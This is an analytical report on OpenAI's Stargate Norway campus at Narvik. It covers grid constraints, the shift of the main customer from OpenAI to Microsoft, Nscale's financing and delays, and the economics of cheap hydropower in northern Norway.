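# Stargate Norway and the siting of frontier AI compute in allied democracies for power

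## Why AI developers look for power abroad

An AI data centre is a building or campus full of specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI models. The largest draw more electricity than a big city. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the biggest one operating in November 2026, the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle, at about 1,037 megawatts of computing hardware. San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. In the United States, where most of the largest sites are, a company can often get the money and chips for a campus before the local grid can supply the power. It can then wait, generate its own power on site, or build in a country that has electricity available.

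In July 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced Stargate Norway, a data center campus near Narvik in Norway's far north. Much of the case for building there rests on the country's abundant hydropower and NATO membership. Developers have looked for a similar mix of power and political safety in the other Nordic countries, the United Kingdom and Canada.

### Training, serving users, and the megawatt

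Companies use the processing capacity of these chips, called compute, for training and inference. Training means feeding a model very large amounts of data until its internal numbers, the model weights, settle into useful values. It keeps large numbers of chips busy together for long stretches. Inference means running the finished model to answer users' requests, so the demand for it rises and falls through the day. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study, assumes that training servers work at 80% of their maximum over a year. It assumes that inference servers will reach only 20% by 2030, because an operator has to own enough of them for the busiest hour and leaves many idle the rest of the time.

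Training can run almost anywhere with power and a good fibre link, so it seems well suited to the Arctic. Inference is often sensitive to delay, which favours sites near users. Smith and colleagues assume that training's share of the power going to AI servers will fall from about 35% in 2024 to roughly 20% in 2030, so a remote campus may end up running inference too. Both training and inference put a copy of the model's weights on the site, and anyone who copied those weights would have the model.

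The usual measure of a site's size is the megawatt (MW), the unit for the rate at which it can draw electricity; 1,000 MW make a gigawatt (GW). Chip counts become outdated quickly because each generation of chips draws more power and does more computation. Megawatts determine how large a connection the grid company has to build, and they give a rough idea of the site's cost. Epoch AI (2025), a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates about $29 billion per gigawatt of total facility power.

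Megawatt figures for data centers can measure different things. Epoch AI's ranking counts only the computing hardware. Epoch AI estimates a whole facility's peak draw, including cooling and losses, by multiplying that figure by about 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for others, which would put New Carlisle at around 1,240 MW. The grid connection that a developer requests is often larger still, because it includes a margin. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* gives the planned first stage as "230MW of capacity" but does not specify whether that is the computing hardware, the whole facility's peak draw or the grid connection.

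Energy is power used over time, and for a whole year the sum is:

annual energy = capacity × 8,760 hours × load factor

Here 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and the load factor is the site's average draw divided by its maximum draw. A 1 GW site running at full power all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). Real sites use less, and how much less depends on the work. Smith and colleagues estimate that an idle AI server draws 20% of its rated power. If a busy server drew its full rating, a training server busy 80% of the time would average 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.2), or 84% of its rating, and an inference server busy 20% of the time would average 36%. One gigawatt of servers would then use about 7.4 TWh a year for training and 3.2 TWh for inference. These inputs are uncertain because they rest largely on conversations with industry experts, some of whom thought that idle servers in commercial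 use might draw as much as half their rating.

Smith and colleagues expect American data centres to use 649 TWh in 2030, 11.8% of the country's electricity. Spread evenly over the year, that is an average draw of 74 GW. But data centres use only about half of their connection capacity, because they keep so much in reserve for faults and maintenance, so the grid would have to provide about 148 GW of connections. A region can therefore have plenty of energy over the year and still lack the line or transformer to deliver another hundred megawatts, so both energy supply and grid capacity matter in northern Norway.

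### How American grid connections became slow

American utilities had little reason to build for about 25 years, because the big expansions of the 1980s and 1990s had left spare capacity and demand grew slowly until about 2023. In *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*, Osmonbekov (2026) quotes Rob Gramlich, president of the consulting firm Grid Strategies, as saying the industry "got out of practice on building new infrastructure". Demand from electric cars, electric heating, new factories and data centres then rose at the same time, with data centres making up about half of the growth. NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, now projects that summer peak demand will rise by more than 224 GW in ten years, an increase 69% larger than the one it projected a year earlier.

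Utilities generally do not connect customers they cannot reliably serve, so the shortage mostly causes waits for connection. Some customers get a provisional connection that the utility may interrupt when the grid is strained. Electrical Contractor, a trade magazine, reports an average wait of seven years for a 100 MW connection in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data centre market, and delivery times of two to four years for large transformers from most manufacturers. New transmission lines can take a decade, according to Quartz (2026). Osmonbekov also cites a median of five years from connection request to commercial operation for power plants completed in 2025. This affects data centres indirectly, because new demand on this scale needs new supply.

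The queues exaggerate demand. In April 2026 the list of large users waiting to connect to the main Texas grid stood at about 410 GW, nearly three times the power Smith and colleagues expect all US data centres to need in 2030. Many of those projects will never be built. Utilities still have to study the applications, and researchers at PNNL, a US national laboratory, point out that utilities have no common method for doing so.

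Regulators have tried to speed up grid connections. In June 2026 FERC, the federal energy regulator, ordered all six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify or reform their rules for connecting large users, and the operators responded in the autumn. PJM, which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States, proposed to study new power plants and new large users together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). That would be much faster than seven years if the construction after the review kept pace. But at the end of November, *Data centers aren't getting the federal fast lane they hoped for* (Allsup, 2026) described the rules as more fractured than ever.

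Some developers have stopped waiting and are building gas-fired generators on their own sites. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, an April 2026 study from the International Energy Agency, estimates that 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas may power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. This approach is expensive because a reliable supply requires 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the site needs, and gas turbines are scarce. Only about a fifth of the American projects that the agency tracked by satellite had begun clearing land or building.

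Analysts disagree about how much power constraints hold American developers back. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* includes a December 2025 essay by Anson Ho and colleagues arguing that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. It also includes a later finding that the record for the largest single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. That growth suggests that power has become slow and costly to get in particular places, but that a determined developer can still find it elsewhere in the country. A site in an allied country therefore has to compete with gas-powered campuses in Texas as well as with waiting for a grid connection in Virginia. Building abroad may not avoid other delays either. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) lists shortages of skilled labour and equipment, and local opposition, among the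 threats to American projects, and a developer can meet all of them in Europe too.

### Stargate and OpenAI for Countries

Stargate began in January 2025 as a $500 billion plan by OpenAI, the cloud provider Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank to build AI data centres in the United States. OpenAI has since extended the name to all its infrastructure work, so the name is a poor guide to who owns or pays for a particular project.

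The Stargate brand also covers capacity that is not yet running. The original commitment was to secure 10 GW in the United States by 2029, and OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) reported in April 2026 that the company had passed that mark. That same month, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) estimated that 0.6 GW was operating, all of it at Abilene, Texas, with six other American sites under construction. The two figures can both be correct because OpenAI counted the capacity it had secured, while Epoch AI counted only energised capacity, which is connected, powered and running.

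OpenAI for Countries is the company's programme for taking Stargate abroad. OpenAI (2025) offered governments help building data centres in their own countries, versions of ChatGPT adapted to their language and public services, and a jointly financed start-up fund, all "in coordination with the US government". Its first goal was ten projects. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) noted that the participating countries would help pay for the infrastructure, and that OpenAI presented the effort as a way to counter China's influence. In its statement on security for the programme, OpenAI also mentions commitments from partner nations to invest in expanding Stargate in the United States.

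The programme has several purposes, and OpenAI does not advertise relief from American grid queues as one of them. In its Norway announcement, the company praises Narvik's hydropower, low-cost energy and cool climate and talks about serving European users, but does not mention the American grid. ITPro's *OpenAI is teaming up with Nscale and Aker to build Europe's first* reports similar remarks by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that Europe needs more compute and Narvik offered the right conditions. Power explains why OpenAI picked Narvik within Europe. The idea that Norway substitutes for missing American capacity is an inference from the state of the American grid, and a campus built for European customers would only partly support it.

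### Who does what at a site

The AI developer, here OpenAI, makes the models and wants the compute, but often owns neither the building nor the chips. A neocloud, such as the British company Nscale, builds or leases data centres and rents out the AI chips inside them. An offtaker is a customer that commits in advance to take a site's capacity. Lenders care a great deal about who the offtaker is, because its rent repays the debt. The landowner sells or leases the plot. The utility, or in the Nordic countries a separate grid company, decides when the site gets its grid connection and how large that connection is.

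Under the original Norwegian plan, Nscale would design and build the campus, and a joint venture split equally between Nscale and the Norwegian industrial investor Aker would own it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Launches Stargate in Europe With Norwegian Deal* (2025) reported that OpenAI had agreed to be an anchor customer, but OpenAI itself said only that it welcomed "the opportunity to be an initial offtaker". At Abilene, Oracle owns the chips but does not operate the facility, according to Epoch AI. These arrangements affect both power and security, because a developer that only rents can leave if the electricity comes late, and a government that wants something from the site may find the local owner easier to pressure than the American tenant.

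### Two kinds of host, two claims

Gulf monarchies compete for these projects with allied democracies, meaning here countries that have independent courts and a defence alliance with the United States. OpenAI's talk of "democratic AI" does not distinguish the two groups, because the first partner in OpenAI for Countries was the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* lists the Emirati company G42 among the partners. The case for preferring an ally needs firmer grounds than the programme's language, and it rests on two claims.

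The power claim is that allied sites supply enough electricity, soon enough and cheaply enough to be worth having. The best evidence for it is power already connected and running, followed by signed grid agreements with firm dates and by power prices that include grid charges and taxes over the life of a contract. Announcements are very weak evidence. The claim would be weakened if connections arrived later than an American alternative, if governments rationed capacity, or if data centres used up the local surplus and the price advantage disappeared. The price advantage could well disappear, since the IEA expects new demand to lower prices where a system has excess supply and to raise them where supply is tight. Grid size is a further constraint. Epoch AI calculates that 30 GW of data centres would equal about 5% of the average load on the American grid and 90% of the load on Britain's.

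The security argument for allied sites is that they avoid the risks of an autocratic host, such as a government that seizes the chips or forces the operator to hand over the weights. The argument would be stronger for a host with laws that bind the government, courts that have enforced those laws against its wishes, and a record of leaving foreign owners in control during a crisis. Allied governments' powers to requisition property, compel access or cut off electricity would weaken it, especially where governments have used them. Even an ally that is much safer than an autocracy might not avoid every risk, since a site there could still face foreign spies, saboteurs or a dispute with Washington over export licences. A few years without incident at allied data centres would be weak evidence of safety, because most of the large AI sites that Epoch AI tracks are in the United States and few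 other governments have yet had one worth seizing.

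## The Narvik campus, from announcement to construction

The Narvik campus is at Kvandal, near the village of Bjerkvik in Narvik municipality. According to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway*, an entry in its satellite-based directory of AI data centres, land clearing was under way by July 2023, two years before OpenAI announced Stargate Norway. Since the announcement, the campus has changed its main customer and its owner, and it has fallen behind its first schedule.

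### The plan of July 2025

Nscale, Aker and OpenAI announced the project on 31 July 2025. Nscale (2025) described a campus of 230 MW with "ambitions to expand by an additional 290MW", which would bring the total to 520 MW. The target was 100,000 Nvidia GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, by the end of 2026.

Nscale and Aker, equal partners in the joint venture that was to own the site, initially committed about $1 billion to a first phase of 20 MW, or 9% of the planned 230 MW. At least $250 million of that was equity, which they would contribute equally. The $1 billion works out to about $50 million per megawatt, well above Epoch AI's general estimate of $29 million. One possible reason is that a first phase includes the cost of roads, electrical works and other infrastructure that later phases share.

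Expansion beyond the first 20 MW depended on finding customers. Nscale wrote that the site could grow tenfold "as customer contracts are secured", but it had not yet announced a signed contract. OpenAI, a possible initial customer, would have the option to take more capacity over time, but it had not announced a commitment to take any.

The partners also promised Norwegian start-ups and researchers priority access to the computing capacity. Public and private users in the UK, the Nordic countries and northern Europe could use any surplus. Nscale would make the waste heat available to local low-carbon businesses, a promise that later became awkward for the company.

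### How Microsoft took OpenAI's place

Two months after the launch, the joint venture signed an agreement to supply Microsoft with AI infrastructure at Narvik, as Nscale noted when it announced a funding round in September 2025. The commitment was worth $6.2 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026). Microsoft was already a large customer at the site while most coverage still treated the campus as OpenAI's.

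In Nscale's September 2025 funding round, Aker put $285 million in cash and the land for the data centre into the company, according to Bloomberg's *UK's Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion in AI Data Center Frenzy* (2025). In return it received 9.3% of Nscale. Aker (2025) told the Oslo stock exchange that it could also convert its half of the Narvik venture into more Nscale shares if Nscale went public.

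In March 2026 Nscale raised another $2 billion in a round led by Aker and the investment firm 8090 Industries, which valued the company at $14.6 billion (Nscale, 2026). The same month, without waiting for a listing, Nscale and Aker folded the joint venture into Nscale, and Aker became Nscale's largest shareholder, according to ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* Aker gave up direct ownership of half the Norwegian campus for a larger share of the British company that now owns all of it. Norwegian investors still have a lot of money in the project, but the site no longer has a Norwegian co-owner with an equal say.

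On 14 April 2026, Nscale announced that Microsoft would take more than 30,000 additional GPUs at Narvik from Nvidia's newer Rubin generation, with delivery in 2027 (Nscale, 2026). Bloomberg reported the next day that OpenAI had been in talks about capacity at the campus but had not reached an agreement with Nscale. OpenAI denied that it had left. "We are moving ahead with our plans in Norway," a spokesperson told ITPro, adding that OpenAI would work with Microsoft "to access compute in Norway", as it already does elsewhere.

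It isn't clear why the talks failed. A week earlier, OpenAI had paused its plans for a British Stargate site, citing energy prices and regulation, but it declined to tell ITPro whether similar concerns applied in Norway. Energy prices are a less likely explanation there, since power is much cheaper in northern Norway than in Britain.

### Who is contracted for what

Some Norwegian reports continued to describe the campus as OpenAI's. *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* (Fenstad, 2026) named OpenAI as the customer at the start of September 2026. At the end of that month, *NVE gir Nscale varsel om tvangsmulkt* (Teknisk Ukeblad, 2026), a story from the news agency NTB, still said Nscale was building for OpenAI under the name Stargate Norway. Neither article cites a contract, and NTB relied partly on the municipality's description of the project. Bloomberg's report that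 there was no agreement is better evidence. It is consistent with OpenAI's own statement that it will get access through Microsoft, which a company with its own lease would have little reason to say.

Microsoft holds the two known customer contracts at Narvik: a $6.2 billion commitment from 2025 and a 2026 order for more than 30,000 Rubin chips. OpenAI has no known contract with Nscale for the site. OpenAI may still run its models there on capacity that Microsoft rents, but its statement to ITPro gave no amount or date.

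This matters for the power claim because a developer that rents a whole campus can plan a large training run around it, while one that goes through a cloud provider shares the capacity with the provider's other customers. Jon Tinter, a Microsoft president responsible for business development, presented the expansion as a way to serve Microsoft's customers as demand grows across Europe, so much of the campus may run ordinary cloud work.

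Nscale, a British company, manages the project alone and, in Epoch AI's judgement, probably owns the chips, which an American company rents. Telecompaper's *Nscale sets up Narvik data centre management JV* reports that in July 2026 Nscale set up a venture called Nordscale Operations with Nordkraft, a Norwegian regional energy group, to manage the data centre facilities. Any assessment of the site's physical security has to consider the American customer, Nscale and Nordscale Operations.

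### The Norwegian state as a lender

On 11 May 2026 Nscale (2026) announced $790 million in new financing for Narvik. Four commercial banks, ABN AMRO, DNB, Nordea and SEB, committed the money together with Eksfin, the Norwegian state's export lender, which also helped lead the arranging of the loan. Nscale did not break the total down by lender, so the size of the state's exposure is unknown. But the Norwegian state now has a financial interest in the campus being finished, as well as a regulatory role.

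The agreement includes an option, known as an accordion, to borrow another $790 million for a further 115 MW, but the lenders have not committed to provide it. Since the two sums are equal and 115 MW is half of the campus's 230 MW, the committed loan was probably sized for the first half of the campus and the option for the second.

The size of the $790 million loan suggests that it is for buildings and electrical equipment but not for chips, which Nscale presumably has to finance separately. For 115 MW of capacity, that is about $6.9 million per megawatt, less than a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate for a complete AI data centre. In February 2026 Nscale had also arranged a $1.4 billion loan that it can draw in stages.

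### What is being built

The contractor is HENT, a Norwegian construction company. Fenstad reports that HENT has contracts for three buildings with a combined capacity of 100 MW. It already had the contract for one 25 MW building, and around the start of September 2026 it signed for two more totalling 75 MW. Work had begun, and HENT planned to finish in 2027.

The 100 MW commitment is 43% of the initial 230 MW originally announced and 19% of the full 520 MW. It is five times the 20 MW that the partners had funded in July 2025.

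NTB reports 230 MW as the grid capacity allocated to the site, so the figure is most likely the size of the grid connection, with the computing hardware drawing less. NTB also writes that the site may expand to 290 MW, whereas Nscale wrote of an additional 290 MW, which would bring the total to 520 MW. Nscale's wording is the better guide to its ambition because it was describing its own plan, but neither version shows that the grid company has agreed to supply more than 230 MW.

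Satellite images give an independent check on progress. In an image from 5 July 2026, Epoch AI saw that cooling equipment looked complete on the first building and was still being installed on the second and third. Construction equipment was visible all around the site. Epoch AI believed no building was operating, and in an update on 24 August it still put running capacity at 0 MW.

Epoch AI nevertheless expected two of the buildings to be fully operational by the end of 2026, with 92 MW of computing hardware. This looks too optimistic. HENT gives a figure of 100 MW across all three buildings and a completion date in 2027, and Microsoft's additional chips are also due in 2027. The images are good evidence of what stood on the site in July, but anyone making a projection from them has to guess at the indoor fitting-out work. The first building could still start before the others, so a small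 amount of capacity may be running by the end of 2026.

Nscale will almost certainly miss the target of 100,000 GPUs set in July 2025. At the original plan's ratio of 2.3 kilowatts per chip, that many GPUs would need the whole 230 MW. HENT is building less than half of that capacity, for completion a year after the target date.

Cooling could cause further delay. In June 2026 local politicians agreed to let Nscale study a plant that would pump cold seawater from near the small-boat harbour and return it warm, according to Digi.no's *Ja til sjøvannskjøling av datasenter i Bjerkvik*. The article says the plant has to be in place before production starts in 2027. The municipality wants Nscale to document how the warmer water would affect marine life around the intake and outlet, and to replace a wood used for play and outdoor recreation if the works damage it. The first building may be able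 to run on the cooling equipment already installed beside it, but in June the permanent system for the campus was still being studied.

### The missing waste-heat study

Almost all the electricity a data centre uses ends up as heat. Norwegian rules require anyone building a data centre of more than 2 MW to analyse how that heat could be used, and to have the analysis approved before construction starts. Approval comes first because pipes and heat exchangers are much easier to plan before the buildings exist.

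Nscale started building at Kvandal without submitting the analysis, according to NVE, the Norwegian energy regulator. NVE raised the matter in the summer of 2026. On 29 September it ordered Nscale to submit the analysis by 15 November and warned that it could otherwise impose a coercive fine. NVE's director Inga Nordberg called the omission serious and a breach of the energy act.

The threat to the project seems small, because NVE warned of a fine, not a halt to construction. The oversight is still odd, given that Nscale had advertised the reuse of waste heat when it launched the project. The case also shows that a friendly host country enforces its rules even against a project that its state lender helps to finance. For a developer, such enforcement is a fairly predictable burden of building in a country under the rule of law.

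### Glomfjord, Nscale's record in Norway

Nscale's smaller data centre at Glomfjord, further south in the same county, is the best available evidence of how well the company delivers in Norway, and its record there is poor so far. In October 2026, 6.4 MW of a planned 30 MW was running, according to ServerNews' *Сдача ЦОД Nscale в норвежском Глом-фьорде отложена на полгода* (2026), which relays reporting by the trade publication Datacenter Dynamics.

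Datacenter Dynamics' sources put the delay at about six months. *Spår børskrasj for KI-sentre som bygges på gigantgjeld* (Osgjerd and Strøm, 2026), published by the public broadcaster NRK, reports that Nscale admitted to four. Both figures may be measured against a schedule that had already slipped. Datacenter Forum's *Nscale* describes an earlier plan to add a 60 MW AI data centre to an existing 30 MW facility at Glomfjord and bring it online in the second quarter of 2025. If the current construction is part of that plan, the true delay is well over a year.

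In December 2025 a fire destroyed electrical distribution equipment at the site, and the cooling system later leaked. According to ServerNews, the fire did not set the project back seriously because temporary generators were powering the cooling at the time, and the leaks took a few weeks to fix. The same sources also mention slow construction work and restrictions from local authorities, which probably contributed more to the delay than the accidents did. Nscale had warned its customer about the delay in advance and paid no penalty.

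Labour is also part of the problem. Glomfjord is small, and Nscale has brought in a 200-room floating hotel to house workers from many countries. Narvik is a larger town, but the 100 MW that HENT is building there is more than three times the size of the Glomfjord campus. A remote site with good access to power can still be slow to build if the developer has to bring in workers.

Glomfjord is a limited guide to Narvik, because Nscale may have learned from its mistakes and an experienced Norwegian contractor has a fixed set of buildings to deliver at Narvik. A similar six-month delay at Narvik would still push some of the capacity planned for 2027 into 2028.

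### Can Nscale pay for it?

Nscale filed to sell shares on the New York Stock Exchange on 18 September 2026. Its prospectus gives a much fuller picture of the company than its press releases had. *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $140.6 million and a net loss of $1.02 billion for the first half of 2026. At the end of August, Nscale had $103.4 billion in active and contracted customer commitments, up to $88.4 billion of it from Microsoft and the AI developer Anthropic.

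Only about 25,000 of the 461,000 GPUs (5%) and $2.6 billion of the contract value (2.5%) were active on 31 August, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale’s Active Contract Value Trails Contract Total as Norway Site Slips* (2026). ServerNews reports that Nscale had five operating data centres with a combined 55 MW, and 12 more in development or under construction. The buildings going up at Narvik would nearly triple the company's operating capacity, which makes the project a big test for a company that took its present name only in 2024.

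An amended prospectus from 12 November showed that contracts in force had risen to $6.4 billion out of $105.8 billion, so Nscale was bringing capacity into service fairly quickly from a low base. Its debt had risen much faster, from $137.4 million at the end of June to $5.5 billion at the end of September (Dina, 2026, *Nscale’s IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt*). If the June figure covers all of the group's borrowing, Nscale had drawn at most a small part of the $790 million loan for Narvik by then, seven weeks after announcing it.

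"We will require additional capital to fund our business," Nscale wrote in the filing. It needs most of that capital outside Norway. Nscale's agreements with Anthropic for a campus in West Virginia are worth up to $44.6 billion, and that campus alone needs at least $30 billion more. Narvik is better placed because it has a committed loan and a customer that can certainly pay. But the same parent company has to finance both campuses, and trouble in West Virginia could slow the purchase of chips for Norway.

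Microsoft has also become choosier about Nscale's projects. *Microsoft dropper enda en Nscale-kontrakt* (Seglsten, 2026) reports that the company pulled out of one in England in October 2026 and in November declined an option to more than double the size of a data centre contract. Microsoft's existing commitments at Narvik are firmer than an option, which a customer can decline without breaking a contract. The two decisions are a better guide to the later stages of the campus, which still need a tenant.

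The share sale meant to raise some of the missing capital has been delayed. Reuters' *AI cloud firm Nscale considers delaying $35 billion listing, The Telegraph reports* (2026) carried the first report of a possible delay on 10 November. By 4 December Nscale had put off the listing to 2027, most likely March, according to Eastmoney's *英国AI云服务商Nscale将IPO推迟至2027年* (2026), which relays a media report. The reasons given were nervous investors and obstacles at building projects in Britain and Norway. Delays at Nscale's sites thus make it harder to raise the money needed to finish them.

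### Promised, contracted, under construction, energised

| Stage | What it covers | Date of evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promised | 230 MW at Narvik, with an ambition for 290 MW more; 100,000 GPUs by the end of 2026 | July 2025 | Nscale |
| Grid capacity allocated | 230 MW | September 2026 | Teknisk Ukeblad |
| Contracted by Microsoft | $6.2 billion commitment | Signed September 2025 | Bloomberg |
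| Contracted by Microsoft | More than 30,000 additional Rubin GPUs, for 2027 | April 2026 | Nscale |
| Contracted by OpenAI | No agreement with Nscale | April 2026 | Bloomberg |
| Financed | $790 million committed; a further $790 million optional, for another 115 MW | May 2026 | Nscale |
| Under construction | Three buildings, 100 MW in all, due in 2027 | September 2026 | Fenstad |
| Energised at Narvik | 0 MW | August 2026 | Epoch AI |
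| Energised at Glomfjord | 6.4 MW of a planned 30 MW | October 2026 | ServerNews |

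## Why power is cheap in northern Norway, and what that is worth

In 2025 northern Norway had the lowest average wholesale electricity price in Europe, about 10 øre per kilowatt-hour (kWh), according to NVE's *Status og utvikling i kraftsystemet 2025-2030* (2026). An øre is a hundredth of a Norwegian krone, so 10 øre per kWh is roughly €9 per megawatt-hour (MWh). In southern Norway the price was 55 to 77 øre.

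When Nscale launched the project, it gave three reasons for the low price of power around Narvik: abundant hydropower, little local demand and limited transmission capacity. Developers usually see limited transmission capacity as a problem, and it helps the campus only as long as the region has more power than it can use or export.

### More water than the region can use

Hydropower supplied about 144 of the 161 TWh that Norway generated in 2025. Much of it comes from reservoirs, which fill with snowmelt and rain in the warmer months and empty over the winter, when Norwegians need the most electricity for heating.

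A reservoir owner pays nothing for fuel, but water used to generate power now can't be used later, when the price may be higher. An owner with a half-empty reservoir therefore asks a high price. One whose reservoir is nearly full must generate or let water go to waste, and so will accept almost any price. Statistics Norway's *Lowest electricity price since 2020* reports that northern reservoirs were above their previous record levels for much of 2025. In central and northern Norway, some of the water ran past the power stations unused.

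Power stations in northern Norway generate about 28 TWh in a normal year and customers there use about 20 TWh, which leaves a surplus of 8 TWh. Statnett, the state-owned company that runs Norway's transmission grid, gives these figures in *Svar på brev* (2026), a letter to NVE. NVE puts the surplus at 9 TWh.

Most of the surplus is in Nordland, the county that includes Narvik. *Kraftløftet Nord-Norge regionalt kunnskapsgrunnlag*, a report from NHO, Norway's main employers' organisation, puts Nordland's surplus at 8.2 TWh. Troms and Finnmark, further north, have a combined surplus of only 0.6 TWh and import power through the winter. Narvik is near Nordland's northern end, close to both large reservoirs and an area often short of power.

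### How a full line splits the market

Norway has five price areas, each with its own wholesale price, and northern Norway is the one called NO4. Statistics Norway's *Lowest electricity price in four years* explains that the areas exist because the grid cannot always balance production and consumption across the whole country. Most trading takes place in an auction the day before delivery:

1. Producers offer power at the lowest prices they will accept, and buyers bid the highest prices they will pay.
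2. The exchange's algorithm matches the offers and bids across all the areas, within the limits of the lines.
3. If the lines can carry all the resulting flows, neighbouring areas get the same price.
4. If a line fills up, no more cheap power can cross it. The price falls on the side with the surplus, and buyers on the other side have to turn to more expensive power stations.

Suppose northern producers offer 3,000 MW in a given hour, local customers need 2,000 MW and the lines out of the region can carry 700 MW. The remaining 300 MW has no buyer, so the price falls until some producers prefer to save their water for later. If they value it at 10 øre, the northern price settles at about 10 øre. Beyond the bottleneck, a German gas power station might set a price of 110 øre in the same hour.

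Southern Norway is well connected to foreign markets with higher prices, so its price often follows theirs. Northern Norway has weaker connections to the south and competes with northern Sweden, which has plenty of wind and hydropower. NVE's *Kraftsituasjonen andre kvartal 2026* (2026) explains that when the wind is strong in northern Sweden, Swedish power fills much of the grid and the price in northern Norway (NO4) drops very low.

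Northern Norway has few power lines, and a storm in March 2025 disabled three of them. Statnett needed until May to replace the pylons that had collapsed in the mountains above Narvik, according to its *Half Year Report 2025*. Prices rose in the balancing market, where Statnett buys changes in production or consumption at short notice. But the ordinary wholesale price averaged only 5.9 øre in March and 2.3 øre in April, according to *4. kvartal 2025*, a quarterly report from the regional power company Helgeland Kraft. Grid damage can threaten supply without making power expensive in an area with a surplus.

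### What the power has cost

Helgeland Kraft gives an average NO4 price of 27.1 øre for 2024 and 10.2 øre for 2025. Prices rose in 2026, as NVE's quarterly averages show:

| Wholesale price, øre/kWh | Q2 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Norway (NO4) | 4.9 | 65.3 | 27.4 |
| Central Norway (NO3) | 14.0 | 105.1 | 80.6 |
| Southwestern Norway (NO2) | 68.2 | 117.7 | 105.8 |
| Northernmost Sweden (SE1) | 11.3 | 76.2 | 40.7 |
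| Germany | 81.6 | 116.4 | 104.4 |
| Britain | 98.6 | 117.5 | 121.3 |

Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the NO4 price rose more than fivefold, but the gap to Germany stayed at 77 øre because German prices rose by the same amount. Northern power was no longer almost free, but it was still much cheaper than power in Germany or Britain. NO4 averaged about 46 øre over the first half of 2026, compared with 110 øre in Germany and 119 øre in Britain.

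The discount can also disappear for a while. In a cold week with little wind in February 2026, the price was 143 øre in NO4 and between 125 and 150 øre in the rest of Norway, according to NVE's *Kraftsituasjonen veke 7* (2026). By the end of August the discount had returned, with prices of 12 øre in NO4 and about 140 øre in central and southeastern Norway, according to NVE's *Kraftsituasjonen veke 35* (2026). On 5 October the NO4 price was 12.6 øre, according to ABC Nyheter's *Nord-Norge* (2026).

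Wholesale prices leave out grid charges and taxes, so they are hard to compare with what factories pay elsewhere. American industrial customers paid roughly 8 US cents per kWh on average in 2024, or a little over 80 øre, including delivery. Power at NO4's 2025 price would be much cheaper, even after adding grid charges and Norway's electricity tax, which has a normal rate of 7.1 øre in 2026. At the early 2026 price of 65 øre, most of that advantage would disappear. Norway's advantage over Britain is much safer, because British wholesale power alone costs more than delivered power in the United States, and British factories pay network charges and levies as well.

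A large customer may also pay a price quite different from the daily market price. Norway's power-intensive industries paid an average of 42 øre in 2025, before grid charges and taxes, largely because they buy much of their power on long fixed-price contracts. A data centre that wants the same certainty has to pay what the seller expects power to be worth in later years. If sellers expect northern prices to rise, a contract signed today will offer a smaller discount.

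### What the discount is worth at Narvik

In its grid applications for Narvik, Nscale assumed that each megawatt of capacity would use about 6.9 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year, according to Viseth (2026), in *Dette burde vært sommerens store nyhet*. That is a load factor of about 79%. For the whole 230 MW:

230 MW × 6.9 GWh per MW = about 1.59 TWh a year

1.59 million MWh × €10 per MWh = about €16 million a year

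Each €10 difference in the price per MWh is thus worth about €16 million a year. In the first half of 2026, power in NO4 was about €56 per MWh cheaper than in Germany, converted at 11.5 kroner to the euro. Over a full year, that gap would save the campus about €89 million, or roughly $100 million. Compared with Britain, it would save about €100 million.

These sums depend on how much of its capacity the campus uses. NVE assumes a load factor of 70% for planned Norwegian data centres, which would reduce the saving from each €10 of price difference to about €14 million. A campus that mostly served users could have a load factor well below 70%. The three buildings under construction, which total 100 MW, would save less than half as much as the full campus.

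The chips cost far more than the electricity. At Epoch AI's estimate of $29 billion per gigawatt, a 230 MW facility would cost about $6.7 billion. If the equipment and buildings lasted five years on average, that would be $1.3 billion a year before interest, and the $100 million saving on power would be about 8% of that. Five years is a rough assumption, since chips become outdated quickly and buildings last much longer. But even with an average life of ten years, the saving would be only about 15% of the annual cost.

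Starting early is therefore usually worth more than cheap power. Assuming equipment lasts five years, a finished 230 MW campus left idle for a month would lose about $110 million of its equipment's value, slightly more than a year's savings on power compared with Germany. A developer that saw the delay coming could buy the chips later, but would still lose revenue. Microsoft's original $6.2 billion commitment at Narvik would bring in about $100 million a month if spread evenly over five years.

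Cheap power can still justify a short wait. If the price gap with Germany lasted 15 years, the total saving would be about $1.5 billion, equal to about 14 months of equipment costs. Price should matter to a developer choosing between sites that will be ready at about the same time, but the start date should matter much more to one facing the seven-year wait for a connection in Northern Virginia.

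Narvik's most valuable asset is probably the 230 MW of grid capacity already allocated to the site. NVE also expects grid capacity, more than power prices, to limit the growth of Norwegian data centres. Such allocations became harder to get in November 2026, when Statnett paused new reservations for data centres until 1 August 2027 at the latest (Enerdata, *Statnett pauses new grid capacity for data centres in Norway*, 2026). But there is no evidence yet that this capacity will let the Narvik site start early.

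### Cold air, seawater and waste heat

Cooling matters mainly because it uses part of the grid connection's capacity. With Epoch AI's multipliers for cooling and losses, a 230 MW connection could support about 164 MW of computing hardware in a less efficient building (230 ÷ 1.4) and 192 MW in a more efficient one (230 ÷ 1.2). The more efficient building could therefore support 17% more computing on the same connection, which is worth far more than the electricity saved.

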